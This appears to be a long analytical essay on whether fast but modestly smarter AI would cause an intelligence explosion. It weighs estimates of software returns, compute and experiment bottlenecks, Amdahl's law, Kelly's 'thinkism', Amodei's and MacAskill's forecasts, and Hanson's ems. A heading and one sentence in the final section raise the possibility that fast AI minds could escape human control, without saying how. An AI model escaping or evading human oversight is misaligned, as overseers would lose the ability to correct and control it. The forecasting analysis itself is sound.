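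Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of a field's workforce with the growth of its software's efficiency, which they usually measure by how much computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson collected most of the estimates below. The estimate for language models comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose figures appear in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

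| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these figures are above 1, but they are very uncertain. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, and Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about the figure for algorithms in general. The estimates also come from periods when researchers had growing computing power, which may have produced some of the gains. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing. They put the chance of a software-driven explosion under those conditions at 30% to 60%.

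Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out the adjustments behind their own estimate one at a time:

| Consideration | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
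| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

Only the starting figure is estimated directly from data on research effort. The adjustments rely partly on judgement, and Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations.

The most important step for premise 1 doubles r because models become more capable. Without it, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow down. On these figures, a feedback loop that mostly produced more copies of equally intelligent systems would probably die out. The loop keeps accelerating only if better software also makes the systems more intelligent, which under premise 1 happens only to a limited extent.

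Davidson and Houlden simulate an explosion by assuming that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software would at first improve about eight times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 2 to 32. In about 60% of their simulations, AI makes more than three years of progress at recent rates in less than one year, and in about 20% it makes more than ten years of progress in that time. They think AI could not make 30 years of progress in one year unless researchers found a radically new approach to AI.

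These forecasts are not fully independent, because Davidson co-wrote both papers and both draw on the same work by Epoch AI. Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in its exact numbers.

### Computing power for experiments

Extra thinking is less useful if there are too few computers to test the resulting ideas. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of the amount of thinking when computing power for experiments stays fixed. If AIs think 30 times as fast, progress is only about 5.5 times as fast. Running 30 times as many copies of the AI makes progress only about 2.8 times as fast, because the copies duplicate some of each other's work. Together, the two changes provide 900 times as much thinking but make progress only 15 times as fast.

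On the same assumption, thinking 1,000 times as fast would make progress about 32 times as fast. Research that takes 999 years at human speed would take about 32 years rather than one.

The square root is an assumption about how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, each experiment needs a fixed amount of thinking and any more is useless. The higher σ is, the more easily plentiful thinking makes up for scarce computing power. The table below shows how much 1,000 times as much thinking would speed up research, assuming that thinking and computing power start with equal weight:

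| σ | Pace of research with 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|
| 0 | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

When σ is below 1, more thinking can speed up research only to a limit. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even infinitely fast thinkers could at most double the pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a software-only explosion would then require proportional improvements to get easier to find as software advances. They consider this fairly implausible because, if it were true, even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion.

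One estimate of σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power, uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. The more strongly companies responded by buying computing instead of hiring people, the higher σ must be. The estimate was 2.58, which means that thinking can replace computing power quite well.

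But experiments on leading models need more computing power as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-frontier experiments each company had the computing power to run, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support either a gain of several hundred times or no gain, depending on how experiments are counted.

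The data are also weak, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

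Other evidence suggests computing power may be less of a constraint. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers said they would work about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Under the square-root rule, they would be 68% slower. But the researchers were imagining a loss of computing power, so their estimates are little evidence of how useful 1,000 times as much thinking per experiment would be.

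Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to work around a shortage of experiments. AI researchers could find mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and compare its results with everything learned before. These methods mostly take patience, so a fast thinker could use them without being more intelligent. Choosing the most promising experiments depends more on judgement. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

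The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If that growth continued, companies could run more than three times as many experiments of a given size each year as the year before, even if thinking could not replace experiments. But the growth depends on how quickly companies can build and equip factories.

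Training new models also takes time. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later run is 10% shorter, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Developers would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run, leaving less to make the model more capable.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The forecasts by Eth, Davidson and Houlden start from AI that can do every task in AI research. Tadepalli considers the period before that point, and objects that the standard model implies enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Under that model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

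He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of AI research that a unit of computing power produces, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If AI does some tasks extremely fast but cannot do others, people have to do the rest and progress depends on them. The most that research can speed up, compared with people working alone, is

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where a is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ now measures how well one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about six times the human pace if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. It rises steeply because people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Below the limit, faster thinking helps. Above it, only AI that can do more kinds of task would help.

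A software-driven explosion therefore needs returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with wide ranges that include values below 1. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. In another 37%, capability grows fast enough but efficiency does not.

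The capability estimate depends on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. This assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Length may not be the only obstacle, because the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed through poor judgement despite having plenty of time. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both of his conditions held.

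### AI research in 2026

AI companies report that their systems do a rapidly growing share of research. Anthropic's figures are the most detailed. Its staff divided the company's research into 378 categories of task, weighted them by working time, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings task by task.

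Under Tadepalli's formula, if Claude could do 26% of the work by itself and infinitely fast, research would be at most about 2.2 times as fast as with people alone. The limit ranges from 1.4 to 5.9 times across his values for σ. The work Claude leads probably speeds up research by less than this because people still supervise it, though Claude also helps with other tasks.

Measures of activity have risen much more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (RSI), Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, and that each person produces eight times as much code. Willison describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding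 agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. These are also company figures, and neither the amount of code nor the spending on agents measures how much faster the models improve.

METR tested results more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, much of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. This was a hard test because the starting point was already highly optimised. Kirgis and colleagues also list a case in which agents did better at a similar task.

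*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks apples only up to a certain height. A faster robot would clear the lower branches sooner, but it would need to be taller to reach the rest. If that describes current agents well, extra speed would bring the easy improvements sooner but achieve little more until the agents became more capable.

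Better evidence would come from measuring how the output of AI research changes as AI does more of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by two METR researchers and seven other economists, sets out simple models of this process (METR 2026). Tadepalli notes that their approach relies on measuring such changes directly, whereas he infers them from past trends.

### Which would grow most

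If a software-driven explosion happened, it might increase the speed of AI systems less than their number or capability. Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that about six years of progress at recent rates would produce about 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If there were initially 30,000 AI systems that matched top experts and thought at 30 times human speed, this progress would lead to 30 million systems thinking at 120 times human speed. The gap in capability between each system and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a typical one.

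This is nearly the opposite of Chalmers's fallback. Davidson and Houlden assume that most of the speed in the example is there from the start.

Better hardware could add more speed, but it would probably come later. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways in which AI could speed up its own development:

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates, with the earlier loops included | Room for improvement |
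|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a model | about 50% | 10¹³ times |
| Chip technology | many months to put new designs into production | about 75% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 90% | 10⁵ times on Earth |

The last column gives Davidson and colleagues' estimates of how far each could increase effective computing power, which combines the amount of hardware with software efficiency. These estimates are very uncertain, and the chances ignore obstacles such as regulation and war. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, because it needs no physical work and AI companies have all the data they need for it. The intelligence and number of AIs could therefore rise a long way before better chips made them think much faster.

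Chalmers's combination of modest gains in intelligence and large gains in speed could still arise if software progress stalled and chips kept improving. But developers could use better chips to train more capable models as well as to run existing ones faster. Gains in intelligence would then stay modest only if intelligence stopped increasing with model size, or increased extremely slowly.

Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect a limit on intelligence just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Like Chalmers, they doubt that humans are close to the upper limit. They also estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, compared with close to 10²⁶ for training the largest models of early 2025. That gap suggests that developers could train human-level systems with much less computing power. It is weaker evidence that they could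 build far more intelligent ones, because a system that needs less computing power to learn the same things can't necessarily learn more.

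## How much faster thinking speeds up science and technology

Premise 4 is that steps other than thinking do not slow the results down. In science this can't be strictly true, since faster thinking doesn't make cells divide faster, and telescopes take years to build. How much the slow steps matter depends on their share of the work, and on whether a slightly more intelligent researcher could manage with fewer of them.

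### Amdahl's law

The usual way to calculate how much faster thinking speeds up research comes from computing. In the 1960s the engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program doesn't speed up the rest, so the rest soon takes up most of the running time.

Suppose a research project takes one unit of time. A share p of this goes on thinking, and the remaining 1 − p goes on everything else, such as growing cells, building equipment and waiting for approval. If thinking becomes s times as fast, it takes p/s instead of p, while everything else takes as long as before. The new total is p/s + 1 − p, so

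speedup = 1 / (p/s + 1 − p).

If thinking takes up 90% of the time in a research project and becomes 1,000 times as fast, while the rest of the work takes as long as before, the project runs 9.9 times as fast. If thinking takes up only half the time, the project runs about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking could not raise these figures above 10 and 2.

The same formula shows that a project can get most of the benefit from much less than a 1,000-fold speedup. With p at 0.9, thinking 10 times as fast makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and thinking 100 times as fast makes it 9.2 times as fast. Today's chips are far below 1,000 times human speed, but this may make little difference in most sciences.

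So far the slow work is a fixed quantity. A more intelligent researcher might reach the same result with less of it, for example by choosing experiments that rule out more possibilities. If better choices cut the slow part by a factor q, then

speedup = 1 / (p/s + (1 − p)/q).

The table below compares thinking 1,000 times as fast with halving the slow work (q = 2), and then combines them.

| Share of thinking, p | Faster thinking only | Half the slow work only | Both |
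|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91 | 1.005 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 1.05 | 19.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured q, but they are the best reason to think that Chalmers's combination could achieve much more than speed alone. If thinking takes up 90% of a human researcher's time on a project, halving the experiments saves only 5% of that time. It saves a researcher who thinks 1,000 times as fast almost half of their time, because experiments take up nearly all of it.

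The calendar time saved also depends on whether the experiments must run in sequence. Doing 25 experiments instead of 50 halves the time if each one depends on the result of the one before, but it saves money and no time if all 50 could run at once.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Amdahl's law keeps the effort on each step fixed, but a laboratory that no longer has to pay for one task can spend the money on another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) allows for this in a model that divides research into tasks for machines and tasks for people, and combines their outputs using an average in which the weakest tasks count most. In earlier work, Jones and a co-author estimated how strongly the weakest contributions hold back the rest in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. For the median field, the result was close to the harmonic mean, the kind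 of average that Amdahl's law uses. This is indirect evidence about AI, because the study compared people with each other, not with machines.

About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything this money pays for, research would become 1.5 times as fast according to Amdahl's law. In Jones's model it would become 2.25 times as fast, because the money saved would go to the remaining tasks and speed them up by another factor of 1.5. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments, which intelligence does not replace. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, research would become 1.44 times as fast in Jones's model.

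Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over researchers' work. With infinitely capable machines, research would run at most four times as fast if AI did a quarter of what human researchers do now, and at most 225 times as fast if it did 90%. A tenfold gain requires AI to do about half. These limits assume that telescopes and centrifuges also become infinitely productive. If half of non-labour spending still went to things AI can't improve, the same formula would lower the limit of 225 to about 18.

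Jones also points out that inverting a single large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up nearly as much. Here, one task takes almost no time, but people still do the others at human speed. The example is less relevant to Chalmers's fallback, in which machines could do all of the thinking and the only remaining bottlenecks would be physical or social.

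### Thinkism and the replies to it

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *Thinkism* on The Technium. He used the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which neglects such bottlenecks. He was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI solves protein folding within hours, orders custom proteins by email, and two days later has the first tools of an advanced nanotechnology. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

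His reason is that thinking can't produce data nobody has collected. Physicists 1,000 times as smart as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. A simulated cell could run faster, but researchers would still have to test the simulation with slow experiments on real cells.

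Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science and might ask questions that no human would. He objected to the idea that results would be instant. But he also suggested that thinking may be only a small part of science, which is a much stronger objection to premise 4. If thinking takes up 10% of research time, doing it 1,000 times as fast speeds up research by only 11%. Halving the number of experiments would speed up research more than any gain in thinking speed could.

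A superintelligence would need the collider too, so Chalmers's fallback depends on whether it could manage with far fewer experiments than a fast, slightly superhuman mind. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, conjectures that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. That would cut the number of experiments by a factor of 100 (q = 100). If half of the work is thinking and thinking is 1,000 times as fast, research would then run about 180 times as fast, compared with four times if q were 2. On those numbers, a large gain in speed with only a modest gain in intelligence would not come close to producing most of the effect.

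The evidence for such a large saving is thin. *Think Twice* cites inventions that came long after people had the means to make them. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, which used about 30 bronze gears to display the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, and nobody made anything as complex for 1,400 years. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, far older than the microscope. But people already had what they needed in these cases, so more time to think might have shortened the delays just as well as more intelligence would have. The cases therefore support premise 3 at least as much as they support a large q.

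The reply also cites an experiment in which people could pick out three-quarters of the faces in a set of images of only 12 by 14 pixels. A well-adapted mind can evidently draw correct conclusions from very little data. But people are unusually good at recognizing faces and have seen thousands of them, so the experiment doesn't show that any mind could do the same with a disease or a particle that nobody has studied before.

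Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that time contributes to progress by allowing events to happen one after another, which he called "serial causal depth". For example, engineers could not have invented the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity. Computers provide a great deal of this depth. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, their conversation would contain about a trillion remarks in sequence. A single processor from 2013 can perform about 100 times as many sequential steps in a day.

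He granted that some sciences would gain little from this. If all astronomers thought twice as fast, they would still be limited by the shortage of telescope time. In theoretical mathematics, he thought the speed of human thought was the only limit. For everything in between, he proposed checking whether laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. He reasoned that a laboratory that does so must be short of thinking rather than equipment, and that most laboratories do.

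The test is weaker than it looks because cells keep growing in an incubator after the staff go home. Where equipment does sit idle, the number of idle hours limits what faster thinking can achieve. A laboratory that uses its instruments for 40 of the 168 hours in a week could use them at most 4.2 times as much. Beyond that, its researchers would have to wait for instruments, as astronomers wait for telescope time.

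Yudkowsky expected faster thinking to lead laboratories to invest in faster instruments, which they have had little reason to do while research has been limited by the speed of human thought. He conceded that building instruments takes much longer than rewriting software. He suggested picturing a fast AI as a high-speed civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access, which would use every connection it had to get better tools. Its wait for those tools might not seem long to people outside the box.

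He wrote that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon. Programs now predict protein structures well, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This does not refute him, because he was imagining a superintelligence that could exploit the predictions, but removing one obstacle to a technology may only expose the next. Thinking alone also did not solve structure prediction, since AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program, learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out.

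### A century of progress in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to estimate how much the slow steps would matter. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. If it is only slightly smarter than the prize winners, it is close to the system in Chalmers's fallback, with the addition of many copies. He expects its effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and making little difference.

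Amodei's reasons for doubting an instant transformation resemble Kelly's. Experiments on cells and animals can go only as fast as the biology allows, and many experiments have to follow one another. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict. Laws, habits and ethical limits slow the use of new methods, and physical laws can't be broken. Amodei expects AI to find ways round many of the other obstacles in time.

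For biology, he guesses that progress would be at least ten times as fast, so that the next 50 to 100 years of discoveries would arrive in five to ten. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Some could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

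If Amodei is right about CRISPR, some of the time that progress in biology takes is spent waiting for an idea, so thinking accounts for more of that time than it appears to. But biologists also spent part of the 25 years between CRISPR's discovery and its use in gene editing doing experiments to find out what it does.

By Amdahl's law, his guess of a tenfold speedup would require thinking to make up 91% of the work in a typical project, if the thinking ran at 100 times human speed. That share would fall to 82% if better choices halved the experiments, and to 53% if they cut the experiments to a fifth. At ten times human speed, a project could become ten times as fast only if it consisted entirely of thinking or needed fewer experiments.

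Amodei also thinks that many and perhaps most of these discoveries are independent, so separate teams could pursue them at once. This explains why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the average pace could be the same. Thousands of projects could each get through several rounds of experiments in a decade, but many would not finish the first round within a year.

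*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also predicts a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the total amount of thinking and calculate that, allowing for harder problems and duplicated work, this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches that of human researchers, so after ten years it is about ten million times as large. That would be enough for more than 300 years of progress if progress depended only on thinking.

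To allow for experiments and equipment, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. This assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If half of research consists of steps that thinking cannot shorten or replace, ten million times as much thinking will only double the pace of research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's other answers are stronger. One is that overall scientific progress is an average, so very rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could outweigh slow ones in medicine. That helps if the rapid advances are useful by themselves, but a new battery, for instance, requires physical tests of its materials as well as calculations. They also expect AI researchers to put enormous effort, even the equivalent of millions of years of human work, into learning as much as possible from each experiment.

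This last point matters for Chalmers's claim because speed could then produce some of the saving that the formula attributes to intelligence. Suppose half of a project is thinking, and a researcher who is 1,000 times as fast puts 100 times as much thought into it. The thinking then takes a tenth of the time. If the extra thought halves the experiments, the whole project runs 3.3 times as fast, compared with twice as fast if the researcher thinks no more than before. Whether more thought can halve the experiments depends on the problem. Particle physicists, for example, could not have worked out what their next collider would find just by thinking more.

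Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the whole forecast, mainly because of the time it takes to put a discovery to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. He separates the invention of a method from the products that use it, their early adoption, and the slower changes people make to take advantage of them. For example, language models were a new method and AI code editors were a product. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that benefits come when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, even if AI improved itself.

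Suppose an invention takes ten years of research, nine of them spent thinking, and then 20 years to come into general use. Thinking 1,000 times as fast cuts the research to about a year, but the total is still about 21 years instead of 30. Slow adoption is a serious reason to doubt that technology would change rapidly, but a weaker reason to doubt that science would. It also affects the delay more than the eventual rate of change. If inventions appear ten times as often, 20 years later they could come into general use ten times as often, provided people can absorb so many changes at once.

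*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because change can start slowly and become rapid later, but it gives no reason to expect that clinical trials or factories will speed up.

*Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, also questions whether more research output means more progress. Academic careers reward publishing, so scientists already produce more papers without a matching rise in discoveries, and AI could widen the gap by making papers easier to write. It could also spread errors among researchers who use the tools without understanding them. A related *Nature* paper by Hao and colleagues (2026), cited in The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, reports in its title that AI tools expand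 scientists' impact but "contract science's focus". These problems arise from how people use AI now. A system with better judgement than the best scientists might avoid them, but a fast system without that judgement could make them worse.

People who predict a compressed century often cite AlphaFold as a precedent. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman quotes Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for the program, comparing its achievement to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, so Hassabis's figure works out to about five years of PhD time for each. Blekhman expects AI to repeat the productivity paradox, in which computers came into wide use long before economists could find much effect on productivity.

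Biology did not advance by a billion years, because working out structures was only one of its tasks. If that task had taken 5% of the time in a typical project, doing it instantly would have made the project about 5% faster. Computers became vastly faster between the 1950s and the 2000s, but the productivity of drug research still fell, as Thorstad describes. Neither case shows what would happen if all the thinking in biology became faster at once.

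### Mathematics, biology and software

Mathematicians have to wait for the outside world less than any other scientists do, but they still have to check results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them might contain errors.

If a specialist needed two weeks to referee each manuscript, one person would take about 28 years to get through the whole collection. Many referees could share the work, although few may be competent in any one subject. Lean proofs remove much of this checking, but somebody still has to confirm that each formal statement means what its author intended. Mathematicians also need time to understand a result before they can build on it. AI systems could go ahead without them, so this bottleneck may slow human understanding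 of mathematics more than mathematical progress.

Some parts of physics are similar. According to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, physicists reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had found a pattern in how gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, scatter off one another. Physicists had been studying these interactions for 40 years. Finding the pattern did not require a new collider, but testing a new theory of particles might.

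Experiments take much longer in biology. Amodei notes that those on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals months, and those on people years or even decades. Suppose a drug takes three years of thinking, two years of laboratory and animal work, and six years of human trials. Thinking 1,000 times as fast would reduce the total from eleven years to about eight. If the laboratory and animal work and the human trials also took only a year each, the total would be about two years. Six of the nine years saved would come from shortening the experiments and trials.

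Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a large study. The number of patients needed generally falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks about two months would have been enough. Designing more effective drugs could therefore shorten trials even if the rules for trials stayed the same. This is some of the best evidence that greater intelligence could shorten the slow part of research, but it applies more to the size of a trial than to the time a disease takes to develop.

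A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it is to credit a discovery to faster thinking. Reuters reported that Anthropic had announced that Claude helped discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude could have sped up only the work that came after those four years.

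Software developers don't have to wait for cells to grow or colliders to run, but faster coding has not led to a proportionate increase in finished software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in releases, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding was about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then make releases less than 1.6 times as frequent. This is a rough estimate, because 180% is the top of the range and more activity does not always mean faster work.

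Much of the other work in software is also thinking, such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and agreeing on changes with colleagues. AI that could do all of this work would remove most of the bottleneck, though it could not do the same for drug trials. People would still have limited time to try new programs, which may be one reason downloads did not keep up.

### Shortening the slow steps

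A reliable simulation can replace an experiment with computing, which faster machines speed up. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. If simulations replaced four-fifths of the experiments, and at ordinary speed took as long as the experiments they replaced, the share of the work that can be sped up would rise from 50% to 90%. Thinking and computing 1,000 times as fast would then make the project 9.9 times as fast instead of twice as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace some physical experiments in fields such as synthetic biology, materials science and robotics.

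Kelly's objection that researchers must test simulations in real time still applies, but they don't need to repeat the full test for every use. A model of the liver that had passed years of tests could screen thousands of drugs in a day, though it can fail without warning on drugs unlike those in the tests. Simulations of chaotic systems face a stricter limit. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, making the initial measurements 1,000 times as precise extends the forecast by only ten days.

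Robots can run experiments overnight and in large numbers. *Think Twice* cites high-throughput screening, in which laboratory robots carry out many chemical or biological tests in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to direct people to run more experiments at first and to use robots later. Robots take time to build, as chip factories do and the Manhattan Project's plants did. But a laboratory waits for its robots only once and can then use them for many projects.

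Running experiments in parallel can sometimes save time even when the choice of each experiment depends on the previous result. Suppose a project needs five rounds, and each result will point to one of three possible experiments for the next. A laboratory could run every experiment that might be needed at the same time, which would take 121 experiments instead of five but only one round of waiting. If better judgement narrowed the choice at each stage from three to two, 31 experiments would be enough, so a modest gain in intelligence would cut the number of experiments by about three quarters. Running them all at once works only if researchers can list the possible experiments in advance and none of them requires materials that an earlier one has to produce.

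Clinical trials are harder to run in this way, because they need willing patients and doctors have to know a treatment is reasonably safe before giving it to thousands of people. Treatments for ageing are even harder to test, because they may take decades to show their full effect. Amodei thinks the most important requirement is probably a reliable biomarker, a measurement that would show early on whether a treatment was slowing ageing. But to confirm that a biomarker predicts how long treated people will live, researchers have to wait and see, unless records from earlier studies already contain the answer.

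## Economic growth, power and human oversight with fast minds

Slow experiments limit what faster thinking can do for science. But an economy can grow without new discoveries, and traders and hackers can act without waiting for experimental results. Fast minds might therefore bring rapid economic growth, shift power or escape human control even if science sped up only moderately.

### An economy of fast copies

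*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the fullest picture of minds that are fast and easy to copy, but hardly more intelligent than people. Its workers are "ems", short for brain emulations, which are computer models of individual people's brains with the same connections and mental habits. Engineers can improve ems only through a limited set of tweaks, but an employer can train one em and copy it a million times. Because employers would copy the most productive people, Hanson expects ems to be about as elite as heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Ems therefore closely match Chalmers's combination of limited intelligence and great speed, but they also exist in large numbers.

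A typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. If the economy doubles every month, a worker at human speed would have to retrain constantly, and ems much slower than the typical one would find their jobs changing before their careers ended. At 1,000 times human speed, a month lasts about 83 subjective years, so an em's training would stay useful for most of its career. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that ems would typically fit a subjective career of a century or more into one doubling of the economy.

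Distance would cut much faster ems off from one another, because they can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if a signal and its reply fit within their reaction time. If a person reacts in a tenth of a second, an em running 1,000 times as fast reacts in a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the ems can be at most 15 kilometres apart, which is the limit Hanson gives. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres. In *Variations*, a chapter of the book, he puts most ems within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed and expects typical speeds to fall slowly as cities grow.

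Hanson predicts that this economy would double every few weeks, compared with about every 15 years today. A monthly doubling would multiply output about 4,000-fold in a year. One of his two arguments extrapolates from past growth. According to his figures, as quoted by Hutter, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The first change made growth about 280 times as fast, and the second made it 60 times as fast. Another jump within that range would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two jumps are very little evidence about whether there will be a third, or how large it would be.

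His other argument starts from how long today's factories would need to produce their own mass in new goods. An economy can't grow that fast for long now, because factories can build machines but not the workers to run them. With ems, factories can produce labour as quickly as any other equipment, so the whole economy can grow as fast as factories can reproduce themselves.

Speed contributes little to this result. Hanson calls it a myth that ems would make the economy grow much faster because they run faster than humans. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so one em at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed and does about as much work. Extra speed would raise growth substantially only if it also made each subjective hour of work cheaper, but with today's language models it makes the work more expensive.

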